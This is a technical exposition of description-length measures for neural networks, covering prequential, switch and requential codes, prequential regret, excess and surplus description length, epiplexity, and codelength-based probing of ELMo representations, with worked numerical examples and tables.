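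The variational code gives the right answer for random labels, but with a wide network it might give the same answer for real ones, since β can return to the prior in both cases. A divergence of zero is therefore weak evidence that labels are random. A two-part code shows more clearly what memorization requires. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained networks in random subspaces on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and once the subspace was large enough to fit them, the compressed network was larger than the training data.

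### The catch-up phenomenon

The 45.3 kbit code for CIFAR-10 is longer than it needs to be because the best network predicts poorly at first. A large network trained on a few dozen photographs tends to overfit them and make confident mistakes on the next ones. If it gives the true class a probability of one in ten thousand, that label takes 13.3 bits, about 10 more than under the uniform code, and the network must predict three other labels perfectly to make up the difference.

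The VGG network began to encode new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 samples. Its total codelength stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000 samples because it first had to offset the extra bits used on earlier labels. The shallow network used more bits than the uniform code on each new block for the first 10,000 labels. Statisticians call this the catch-up phenomenon. A prequential codelength can therefore be long because the learner performs poorly on small samples, even if it eventually learns the mapping well.

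To remedy this, Blier and Ollivier let Alice choose for each block among the uniform code, the small convolutional network and the two versions of the VGG network. This switch code reduced the CIFAR-10 total from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. On MNIST it saved only about 50 bits, for a total of 4.05 kbits.

Alice chooses the model by looking at the labels she is about to send, so she has to tell Bob her choice. If s is the full list of her choices, and they have agreed in advance on a probability π(s) for every possible list, the total is

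L_switch = −log₂ π(s) − Σ log₂ pₛ(yᵢ|x₁, …, xᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where pₛ is the prediction of whichever model s assigns to that label. The first term is small. Naming one of four models for each of the 13 blocks after the first takes 2 bits per block, or 26 bits in all, to save more than 10,000.

Without that term the code would not be valid, because Alice could benefit from luck. Among a million models that guess at random, one will probably do unusually well on the next few labels, and using it would seem to compress labels that have no pattern. Counting the log₂ N bits needed to name one of N models removes this advantage, because the chance that the best of them saves more than log₂ N + k bits on random labels is at most 2^(−k).

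Training several architectures side by side is cumbersome, so Blier and Ollivier also tried the variant mentioned earlier, in which Alice uses a single network and chooses before each block only how many passes it trains for. When there are few labels, she can use a network that has barely trained and still spreads its probability almost evenly, then switch to one that has trained for longer as labels accumulate. This self-switch code came to 34.9 kbits on CIFAR-10, about 300 bits more than switching between architectures. On MNIST, both codes came to 4.05 kbits. Most of the excess in the original 45.3 kbits on CIFAR-10 therefore came from training for the wrong length of time.

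Bornschein and colleagues provide further evidence that size alone does not cause the slow start. They adjusted their networks' confidence as the labels came in. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 101-layer network then had an advantage over shallower ones from the beginning of the sequence. On CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, making a VGG network narrower made its predictions worse throughout. Overconfidence on small samples seems to explain the slow start better than the number of parameters does.

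### Shorter codes since 2018

Bornschein and colleagues also obtained shorter codelengths than Blier and Ollivier did in 2018, using a training scheme that needs less compute and updates one network continually. The following table converts their results from nats to kbits.

| Labels | Uniform | Prequential, 2018 | With switching, 2018 | Bornschein and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.10 | 4.05 | 3.0 |
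| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 45.3 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 332 | – | – | 126 |
| ImageNet | 12,800 | – | – | 2,780 |

Their CIFAR-10 code is about 30% shorter than the 45.3 kbits of the plain prequential code, which they use as the baseline, but about 8% shorter than the switch code. The ImageNet result is a larger advance, since the best earlier result they cite is about 4,790 kbits. Both appear to be the shortest published codes for these datasets' labels using networks trained from scratch. They use 0.64 bits per label on CIFAR-10 and about 2.2 on ImageNet, which is about 19% and 22% of the uniform code's length.

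Two-part codes have improved too. Lotfi and colleagues combined random subspaces with weights restricted to a few distinct values, which are also adjusted in training. The network behind their best guarantee on MNIST test error takes 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3 kbits, and the one for ImageNet takes 46.3 kilobytes, or about 370 kbits. These sizes leave out the labels, so they aren't directly comparable with the prequential totals. The weights of the MNIST network do take only about a third of the 9.28 kbits that those of the random-subspace network took in the 2018 comparison.

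Recent research has mostly used such codes to study generalization, not to set new records for compressing labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* applies Blier and Ollivier's scheme, with 40 blocks, to 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100 to predict the gap between training and test performance. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) study models that generate text and images. In their code, a model trains on samples it has produced itself, and the message records only which samples a stronger model selected. This code often describes a trained model in orders of magnitude fewer bits than prequential coding does, but it can't replace prequential coding for sending a given set of labels, because the receiver never gets the original data.

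## Separating the complexity of the mapping from the cost of the data

Label noise adds bits to a prequential codelength that don't reflect the complexity of the mapping. Suppose a simple rule decides whether an image gets the label yes or no, but annotators press the wrong button at random one time in ten. Even with a model that has learned the rule exactly, encoding the mistakes takes about 0.469 bits per label, or about 23,450 bits for 50,000 labels. Doubling the number of labels doubles this amount, although the rule stays the same.

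Qiu and colleagues split the expected codelength into the randomness of the data and what the model has yet to learn. For independent labels that follow a true distribution P, the split is

E[L_preq] = n·H(Y|X) + Σ E[KL(P‖pᵢ₋₁)], with i running from 1 to n.

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about a label that remains for someone who knows both the input and P. On average, every code needs at least that many bits per label. KL(P‖pᵢ₋₁) is the number of extra bits needed to encode label i because the model trained on the earlier labels still differs from P. This number shrinks as the learner improves.

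Kolmogorov complexity has a similar split. Elmoznino and colleagues write it for a semantics function f, which maps sentences W to the vectors Z that they stand for:

K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

K(f) is the length of the shortest description of the mapping, and K(Z|W, f) is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. We need K(f) alone to measure the mapping's complexity, but the prequential code gives only their total.

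### The area above the final loss

The usual remedy is to subtract the codelength of the same labels under the final model:

K(model) ≈ L_preq − L_final, where L_final = −Σ log₂ pₙ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

Suppose Alice sends 1,600 labels, each with four possible values, and retrains her model after 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. The final model, trained on all 1,600, needs 0.5 bits per label.

| Labels | Bits per label | Bits for the block | Bits above the final loss |
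|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 150 |
| 101–200 | 1.6 | 160 | 110 |
| 201–400 | 1.1 | 220 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.8 | 320 | 120 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.6 | 480 | 80 |
| Total | – | 1,380 | 580 |

Encoding all the labels with the final model would take 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 bits, which leaves 580 bits for the model. On a plot of the learning curve, these 580 bits are the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses this area as the description length of the final model.

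If Alice sends another 1,600 labels after the learner has stopped improving, L_preq and L_final both grow by 800 bits and the difference stays at 580. The subtraction also works well on the toy language with every sentence repeated 50 times. The learner that always left some probability on wrong answers needed about 716 bits for that list, and its final model would need about 670. The difference is 46 bits, close to the 48 that came from learning the words.

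Small errors in the final loss matter, however, because the estimate multiplies them by the number of labels. If the final model in the table had a loss of 0.4 bits per label instead of 0.5, the estimate would rise from 580 to 740 bits. The estimate also depends on which labels we use to measure the loss. A network that has memorized part of its training set might have a loss of 0.05 bits per label on the training labels and 0.5 on new ones. Using the training labels gives an estimate of 1,380 − 80 = 1,300 bits, more than twice the 580 bits from new labels.

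### Where the subtraction comes from

The justification is a property of Kolmogorov complexity called symmetry of information. Write p for the final model, and let x and y be the full lists of inputs and labels. Then

K(y, p|x) = K(p|x) + K(y|x, p),

up to a term that grows at most logarithmically. In other words, one of the shortest ways to describe the labels and the model together is to describe the model first and then use it to describe the labels.

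K(y, p|x) and K(y|x, p) both have computable upper bounds. Alice's message gives Bob both the labels and the final model, so K(y, p|x) is at most L_preq plus K(learner) and a constant. Anyone who has the final model can decode the labels from L_final bits, so K(y|x, p) is at most L_final plus a constant. Solving for K(p|x) and replacing each complexity with its codelength gives L_preq − L_final.

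*Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) used this idea to define a measure of the information in a network. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applied it to large language models and found that the information in a model grows more slowly than its training set. This would mean that the models become simpler relative to their training data as they are trained on more text.

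### Where it stops being a bound

The argument fails if codelengths replace the complexities, because codelengths are only upper bounds. If one number is at most 1,380 and another is at most 800, these bounds barely constrain their difference. The true values could be 1,200 and 300, which differ by 900, or 850 and 750, which differ by 100. An upper bound on K(p|x) would require a lower bound on K(y|x, p), which a codelength can't provide.

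The estimate can be too low. For example, a learner could copy every label into spare weights but always predict with uniform probabilities. For random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, L_preq and L_final would both be 166 kbits, so the estimate would be zero, even though the weights would contain about 166 kbits of information from the stored labels.

The estimated complexity can also be too high if the learner predicts badly at first. Blier and Ollivier's switch code saved 10.7 kbits on CIFAR-10 by using other predictions early on. With or without switching, Bob can train the same VGG network once he has all the labels, so L_final is the same. But the estimated complexity of the network differs by 10.7 kbits.

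We can't find the model's share by inspecting the message either. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that every bit in the message encodes a label, not a weight. In the example, Alice can't remove 800 bits and leave Bob with 580 that describe the network.

The whole message gives a valid bound on the complexity of the final model: K(p|x) ≤ L_preq + K(learner) + constant. This bound includes all the noise in the labels, which the subtraction was meant to remove. Several 2026 papers try to give the difference a precise meaning or replace it with a proper code.

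### Prequential regret and the weights

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses the same subtraction and examines what the difference bounds. It defines prequential regret as L_preq − L_final, with L_final measured on the training labels. For the memorizing network above, the regret is 1,300 bits.

The separation uses a distribution over trained weights. For fixed inputs x, we draw a list of labels from the true distribution P, train the network and record its final weights θ. Repeating this with new labels shows how often the learner produces each set of weights, and we write that probability as T(θ|x). A code based on it describes the weights in −log₂ T(θ|x) bits, so weights that the learner often produces get short descriptions.

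The theorem states that the expected regret is at least the expected length of this description. For training with a fixed seed, it reads

E[L_preq − L_final] ≥ H_T(θ|x) + KL(P‖Q_preq).

H_T(θ|x) is the average of −log₂ T(θ|x), and Q_preq is the probability the prequential code assigns to a whole list of labels. The divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the regret.

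The proof needs one condition:

p_θ(y|x) ≥ T(y|x, θ).

The left side is the probability that the final network gives to all its training labels together. The right side is the probability that someone would give those labels after seeing only the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. Under this condition, the regret, which equals log₂ [p_θ(y|x)/Q_preq(y|x)], is at least log₂ [T(y|x, θ)/Q_preq(y|x)]. With a fixed seed, Bayes' rule gives T(y|x, θ) = P(y|x)/T(θ|x). Substituting this gives

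L_preq − L_final ≥ −log₂ T(θ|x) + log₂ [P(y|x)/Q_preq(y|x)],

and averaging over the labels gives the theorem.

If training is random, part of the information in the weights comes from the random choices rather than the labels. The bits-back argument from the variational code removes that part. H_T(θ|x) then becomes the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the inputs.

#### When the condition fails

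Suppose 1,000 equally likely lists of labels all lead to the same weights. Someone who knows the weights can only give each list a probability of 1/1,000, which corresponds to about 10 bits. The network then meets the condition if encoding all its training labels together takes no more than about 10 bits.

An underfitted network fails the condition because it gives its training labels too little probability. Strong memorization can also break the condition. If the weights identify the labels almost uniquely, T(y|x, θ) is close to 1, so the network meets the condition only if it predicts every training label with near certainty.

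*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* regards it as typical for many lists of labels to lead to the same weights, but acknowledges that nobody can check this condition directly for a real network. The condition may be hard to satisfy, because changing one label in a network with millions of weights will usually change at least the last digits of some of them. Nearly every list could therefore lead to a different set of weights.

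A failure may do little harm when the network fits its training labels well. With a fixed seed, the weights depend only on the labels once the inputs are given, so H_T(θ|x) can't exceed the entropy of the labels. The expected value of L_preq, the full prequential codelength, is at least that entropy and therefore at least H_T(θ|x), without any condition. Subtracting L_final can then violate the bound by at most L_final. But if L_final is close to zero, the regret is nearly the whole codelength, including the bits for noisy labels.

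#### Why this is not the complexity of the mapping

The description length under T can be zero for a very complex mapping. Suppose a single random shuffle permanently assigns an object to each sentence in the toy language. P then gives that list of objects a probability of 1. Training with a fixed seed always produces the same weights, so T describes them in zero bits, even though K(y|x) is close to the size of the whole table.

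The code based on T is so short because Bob needs to know P to use it, and P already contains the mapping. The program in K(y|x) is not given P. The theorem therefore measures how much the weights vary when the labels vary, not how long a program for the mapping must be.

#### The test on CIFAR

The paper's CIFAR experiments test whether the regret predicts the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. The 540 CIFAR-10 networks were residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. They covered every combination of three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each combination was trained with four seeds on each of five random subsets of 15,000 images. The correlations include only networks with training accuracy above 85%.

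The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap in both loss and classification error. The best competing measure, which combined the information in the weights and in the internal representations, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. A measure of the information in the weights alone reached only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error.

On CIFAR-100, the paper reports similarly strong correlations for 99 networks. Three had negative regret, which can't bound a description length. These three had training accuracy below 25%, apparently because of excessive weight decay. Their final models predicted the labels worse than the sequence of earlier models had, so L_final was longer than L_preq.

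The high correlations are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. Regret per label is the average loss on labels the network had not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the test loss minus the same final training loss. Both subtract the same number from a loss on unseen examples, so we would expect them to correlate even if regret carried no information about the weights. The result does show that one can estimate the gap without a separate test set.

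The paper also uses the theorem to derive a guarantee on test error, but the guarantee can't rule out any error rate. It allows for all C(m+n, m) possible random splits of the data into m training and n test examples. Even if the network got every test label wrong, a random split would have put n of its errors in the test set with probability at least 1/C(m+n, m), and the guarantee only excludes events less likely than that. The version for random training has the same problem when the training error is zero.

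### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts the loss on new examples instead of the loss on the training labels:

EDL = L_preq − n·L_test(θ*),

where θ* is the final set of weights and L_test is its average number of bits per test label. In the earlier example, EDL is 1,380 − 1,600 × 0.5 = 580 bits. The regret of the same network was 1,300 bits, and the other 720 are what it learned about particular training labels and can't use on new ones.

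The difference is larger for random labels. A network that memorizes 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels has an L_final near zero, so its regret is at least about 166 kbits. The paper argues that EDL is zero on average, because nothing in the training labels helps to predict new ones. This holds if the network keeps its predictions close to uniform. But if it becomes more overconfident during training, its final test loss exceeds its average loss on each new label as it arrived, and EDL is negative.

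EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Using a large learning rate or training long after the best stopping point can violate this condition. Because the test set is finite, a single measurement can also be slightly negative even when the expected value is not.

Surplus description length is similar to EDL, but it subtracts the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach instead of L_test. That lowest loss is usually unknown, whereas L_test can be estimated from a test set. The final model can't beat the best one on average, so its expected EDL is at most the surplus description length. The two agree when training finds a nearly optimal model. If the learner stops early at a high loss, EDL can be small because the learner has failed to learn most of the mapping.

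EDL also depends on where training starts. The paper developed it to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out a skill a pretrained language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If the model already predicts the labels perfectly, EDL is zero, however complex the mapping is. EDL therefore measures what training on a particular set of examples added to a particular learner.

A learner may need few bits to make a large improvement. In the earlier example, the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 bits per label. On 1,600 labels, that is a 2,400-bit improvement over the starting model, but EDL is only 580 bits because most labels arrived after the loss had fallen. If the learner had reached 0.5 bits after the first 100 labels, EDL would have been 150 bits for the same improvement.

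One example can also provide many bits of information. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts yes for the next input. If the answer is yes, the learner knows the rule. It had given yes a probability of 1/1,024, so the label takes 10 bits to encode and adds 10 bits to EDL. The paper gives the logarithm of the number of labels, one bit here, as the most such an example can add, but this limit holds only for the average over both possible answers.

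Learning a rule for rare inputs reduces the expected loss on new data only slightly. If the rule saves 4 bits per label but applies to 1% of inputs, it reduces the average test loss by 0.04 bits. The rule may be as complicated as one that applies to every input. Two mappings can therefore have the same K and very different effects on the loss.

### Epiplexity and a code for the model alone

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* starts from what an observer with limited computing time can learn. Consider every program that gives probabilities to the data and runs within a time limit T. Among these, choose the program P* with the smallest total of its own length and the expected codelength of the data:

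P* = argmin { |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)] }.

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected codelength under P* is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure the observer can use, while time-bounded entropy captures what still looks random to the observer. A conditional version covers labels given inputs.

The time limit makes this different from Kolmogorov complexity. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the seed reproduce it. For an observer limited to fast programs, it has near-maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

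The paper illustrates the difference with cellular automata, in which a row of 64 cells changes step by step under a fixed rule. The task is to predict the row after 48 steps. A program of a few lines can compute the answer for any of the rules, so K(y|x) is small for all of them. Language models trained on the task learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30, so epiplexity was low for both. Epiplexity was high for rule 54 because the loss kept falling slowly during training.

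To estimate epiplexity, the paper trains networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and looks for the shortest total description within a computing budget. Its simplest estimate of |P*| is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The paper calls this estimate useful but not rigorous.

One problem, already described, is that a difference between two upper bounds isn't an upper bound. The other would remain even if both codelengths were exact. Symmetry of information shows that a short program for the model exists, but not that the program is fast. If it took far longer to run than training the network did, as it might, it wouldn't count under the time limit.

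Symmetry of information can fail under a time limit. Some functions are thought to be easy to compute but hard to reverse. A fast program can compute the output from the input, but given only the output, it may have to encode the input as if it were random. Describing the input first and then the output therefore takes fewer bits than describing them in the opposite order. Without a time limit, the order would make almost no difference.

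#### Coding the training of a student

The stricter alternative is the requential code of Qiu and colleagues, in which a model that generates data trains on its own samples. Alice has a teacher model, usually one that trains on the real data as the process goes on. Bob never receives it. As in prequential coding, both start with the same model, here called the student, and the same random seed. They then repeat these steps:

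1. Both use the seed to draw the same numbered list of samples from the student.
2. Alice picks one so that, over many repetitions, her choices follow the teacher's distribution.
3. She sends its number in the list.
4. Both train their copy of the student on that sample.

The message is short when the student already resembles the teacher. If the two are identical, Alice can always pick the first sample. If the teacher gives a certain sample eight times the student's probability, she may have to look through roughly eight times as many candidates, and naming one of eight takes 3 bits. On average, a step takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead. The total is

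L_req ≈ Σ KL(teacherₜ‖studentₜ), summed over the training steps t.

Bob can rebuild the student from these bits alone, in about the time that ordinary training takes. The number of bits is therefore an upper bound on the complexity of the student, up to K(learner) and a constant. Noise in the real data does not by itself add bits, because Alice never has to send a particular real example.

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on models with 100 million parameters, each trained on two billion tokens (units of data, such as characters or pixels). The prequential codelength was longer than the 3.2 billion bits it would take to store every weight at 32 bits. The requential code needed less than 4 bits per weight. Its length was also well below the estimate from the subtraction, even though that estimate isn't the length of any code Bob could decode.

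In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the subtraction typically gave values several times larger than the requential code. The two correlated well across datasets, especially similar ones, but this correlation is not guaranteed. The paper recommends the subtraction for rough rankings when a loss curve is already available, and the requential code for accurate estimates, though it takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute.

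A requential codelength describes the student, which copies the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. For an already trained network, the code therefore describes only a student that imitates the network, possibly with a higher loss. Sending the message can also be impractical, because the number of attempts needed to find a suitable sample can grow exponentially with the divergence.

The length still depends on the learner. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, larger models reached the same loss with fewer bits, partly because they used more computation. The length also never falls during training, so it includes bits for anything the student learned early and later forgot. A shorter description of the final student may therefore exist.

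## Probing: how many bits it takes to read a property from a representation

The codelengths so far describe learners that work directly on images or sentences. Prequential coding can also measure how much is left to learn once a trained network has processed the inputs. A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. To find out what these vectors contain, researchers usually keep the network fixed and train a probe, a small model that predicts a property such as the word's part of speech from the vector alone. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, they conclude that the network represents the property.

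### Why accuracy can mislead

Two earlier results cast doubt on that conclusion. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported in 2018 that probes also do well on vectors from networks with random weights. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed that a probe can score well on labels that have nothing to do with language. In what they called control tasks, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Table" might always be a verb, and "quickly" a noun. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them itself.

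Researchers responded by shrinking the probe or its training set until the probe scored clearly better on real labels than on random ones. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing the probe with the largest gap between its accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones. Voita and Titov wanted a score that needs no such tuning, so they used the codelength of the labels given the vectors. Alice and Bob both have the vectors, and Alice sends Bob the labels using the block procedure described earlier.

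A control task, like the random mapping in the toy language, is a table with one random entry per word. By the counting argument, almost no such table has a description much shorter than its entries, however good the vectors are. Real parts of speech follow patterns that many words share. If nouns have similar vectors, a probe trained on a few hundred examples can predict the labels of thousands of nouns it has not yet seen, so those labels take few bits to encode.

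### Real and random parts of speech

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces three vectors for each word. The layer 0 vector depends only on the word itself, while the vectors from layers 1 and 2 also depend on the rest of the sentence. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, using 950,028 labelled words from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English. The main probe was a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

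The first block held 0.1% of the labels, about 950, which Alice sends with the uniform code. This takes roughly 5 kbits. Each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the share sent, to 0.2%, 0.4%, and so on up to 50% and 100%, so the last block held half of all the labels. Voita and Titov used a separate development set to decide when to stop training, so strictly Alice should also send Bob the stopping points and the changes in learning rate, which would take only a few bits per training run.

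| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control task | Codelength, real labels (kbits) | Codelength, control task (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random control labels than on the real ones. The control label depends only on the word, and the layer 0 vector identifies the word, so a probe with enough examples can learn every word's label. The real label of a word like "run" depends on the sentence, which the layer 0 vector doesn't encode. Accuracy measures how well the probe predicts after training. Codelength also reflects how many labels the probe needed to reach that accuracy, and it is 75% higher for the control task.

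The gap widens in the higher layers. Context helps determine a word's real part of speech, so the codelength for part of speech falls by almost half between layers 0 and 1. Context also makes the word's identity harder to recover from its vector, so memorizing the table takes more examples and a longer code.

The accuracies for layers 1 and 2 are too close to rank the layers. With one random seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The codelengths for the two layers were clearly different with all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

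Voita and Titov also repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the probes and higher on the real labels for the two narrowest. The codelength was shorter for the real labels with every probe. They conclude that their method needs no search for probe settings. This holds for the order of the scores, but the codelengths for the random labels varied considerably. At layer 0, the real labels took between 163 and 173 kbits and the random ones between 275 and 438, with the longest codes coming from the narrowest probes.

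### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with an untrained network that kept ELMo's layer 0 but had random matrices in place of all the weights above it. They trained probes on seven labelling tasks: part of speech, the type of a phrase, the grammatical relation between two words, the kind of entity a name refers to, the role a phrase plays in an action, whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and how two nouns are related. The table gives results for layer 1, with the layer 0 codelength for comparison.

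| Task | Accuracy, trained / untrained | Layer 0 (kbits) | Layer 1, trained (kbits) | Layer 1, untrained (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0% / 90.3% | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% / 84.4% | 381 | 212 | 365 |
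| Coreference | 92.9% / 90.7% | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained network gives shorter codes than random weights on all seven tasks. Random weights still give shorter codes than layer 0 alone on six of them, because even a random mixture of neighbouring words carries some information about the context. On coreference, random weights give a longer code than layer 0 alone.

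The contrast between codelength and accuracy is partly a matter of scale. For parts of speech, the error rate almost doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, a larger relative change than the rise in codelength from 192 to 294 kbits. The difference looks small when reported as accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7%. The control task at layer 0 is better evidence for the method, because accuracy and codelength rank the results differently there.

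### Agreement with the variational code

Voita and Titov also computed variational codelengths, which include the bits for the probe's weights. Blier and Ollivier had found the variational code far longer than the prequential one on images. In the probing experiments the two were close, and the prequential code was 6 to 17% longer for parts of speech and the control tasks. Voita and Titov suspect that the earlier result came from the variational method Blier and Ollivier used. Their own method used a prior that removes unneeded units during training. A probe is also much smaller than an image classifier, which may have helped keep the variational code short.

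The number of units that training removes from a probe is another indication of how complicated the mapping is. A mapping that takes few examples to learn also fits into a small probe. At layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the control task.

The two codes agree less where the differences are small. On coreference at layer 2, the variational code was shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kbits, against 56.8 for the trained one), whereas the prequential code was shorter for the trained network (55 kbits, against 65). The codes also rank layers 1 and 2 differently for entities and for relations between nouns. The prequential codelengths for these two tasks are slightly shorter at layer 2, although Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task.

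### Rankings that change with the amount of data

The codelength is the area under a learning curve up to the last label, so it depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that its ranking of two representations can therefore reverse as the dataset grows.

They illustrate this with a parity problem. Each input is a string of 1,000 random bits, and its label is 1 if a fixed, secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong one time in ten, and the other is the raw string.

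A learner can use the noisy copy almost immediately, but its accuracy can never exceed 90%, so each label takes 0.469 bits on average. With the raw string, each labelled example gives one linear equation about the secret subset. A learner that solves these equations can predict a new label with certainty if the new input is a linear combination of earlier ones. Otherwise both labels are equally likely, and the label takes one bit. After 1,000 linearly independent inputs, the learner knows the subset and later labels take no bits.

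| Labels sent | Codelength, noisy copy | Codelength, raw string | Final accuracy, noisy copy | Final accuracy, raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 234 | 500 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 703 | 1,000 | 90% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 4,690 | 1,000 | 90% | 100% |

The codelengths of the two representations cross at about 2,130 labels. Their ranking by accuracy changes much earlier, soon after 1,000, so with 1,500 labels the more accurate representation has the longer codelength.

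Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They compared three representations of MNIST images: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and an eight-number summary from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images. With 60 labels, the summary gave the shortest code, 24% shorter than the CIFAR-10 network's, but with 31,936 labels, the CIFAR-10 network's code was 56% shorter than the summary's.

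They then repeated Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment at different dataset sizes. With 461 labels, layer 0 of ELMo had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. Voita and Titov used twice that many labels, so the objection does not overturn their ranking for parts of speech. It matters more for their smallest task, relations between nouns, which has only 6,851 labels. Layers 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 kbits on that task.

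### Fixing the loss instead of the number of labels

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε in advance and measuring how much it takes to reach it. Let L(i) be the expected loss on new examples after the probe has trained on i labels. They define surplus description length as

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), with i running from 1 to infinity,

and ε sample complexity as

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

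SDL is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at ε, and εSC is the number of labels at which the curve reaches that line. If the loss stays at or below ε after reaching it, further labels change neither number. If the data run out before the loss reaches ε, each result is only a lower bound, and Whitney and colleagues' published software reports it as one.

With ε = 0.1 bits in the parity example, the raw string has an SDL of about 900 bits and needs about 1,000 labels. The loss on the noisy copy never falls below 0.469 bits, so both of its scores are infinite. In the part-of-speech experiment, also with ε = 0.1, layer 1 reached the target after about 238,000 labels and layer 2 at the next size tested, 474,838 labels. Layer 0 had not reached it at that size. With 461 labels, no layer had reached the target, so the method gave no ranking.

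Subtracting ε also enlarges the relative differences. At 474,838 labels, layer 2's codelength is 24% longer than layer 1's, but its SDL is 2.6 times as large, because most of the bits in both codelengths come from the loss of ε per label that SDL subtracts.

The ranking now depends on ε. If ε is 0.5 bits in the parity example, the noisy copy meets the target almost immediately, while the raw string still needs about 1,000 labels and has an SDL of about 500 bits. Whitney and colleagues regard this as an improvement because ε makes explicit what counts as solving the task, whereas dataset size is often arbitrary. An engineer can choose ε based on a product's requirements. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and setting ε to its validation loss, which guarantees that the target is attainable.

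Excess description length (EDL), described earlier, subtracts the final test loss, so it doesn't require choosing ε. But the final loss depends on the number of labels, so EDL still depends on the dataset size. The noisy copy would also have an EDL close to zero at every size, because the learner has almost nothing to learn from it, even though the learner's predictions never improve. EDL is therefore only informative for comparing representations when considered alongside the loss that the probe reached.

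### Does the score describe the representation or the probe?

All of these scores depend on the probe as well as the vectors, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. In the parity example, the raw string wins in the long run only because the learner solves linear equations. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are bad at learning parities over many bits, so an ordinary probe might never do better than chance, and the noisy copy would win at every dataset size.

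Whitney and colleagues point out that replacing the probe with mutual information would defeat the purpose of scoring representations. Mutual information measures how much the best conceivable predictor could reduce uncertainty about the label. The vectors are computed from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does, and the raw text would always score at least as high as the best network's vectors. An encrypted message would also score as highly informative about its contents, even for someone without the key. A representation can be better than its input only for a learner with limited data or computation, so a useful score has to specify such a learner.

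In Voita and Titov's experiment with ten probes, the longest code for real part-of-speech labels at each layer was at most about 10% longer than the shortest. That difference is smaller than the gap between layers 1 and 2 for any single probe. But all ten probes were small fully connected networks with the same optimizer, so the experiment only measures variation within one family. Whitney and colleagues suggest agreeing on a standard probe for each benchmark, or combining several by switching between them as Blier and Ollivier did.

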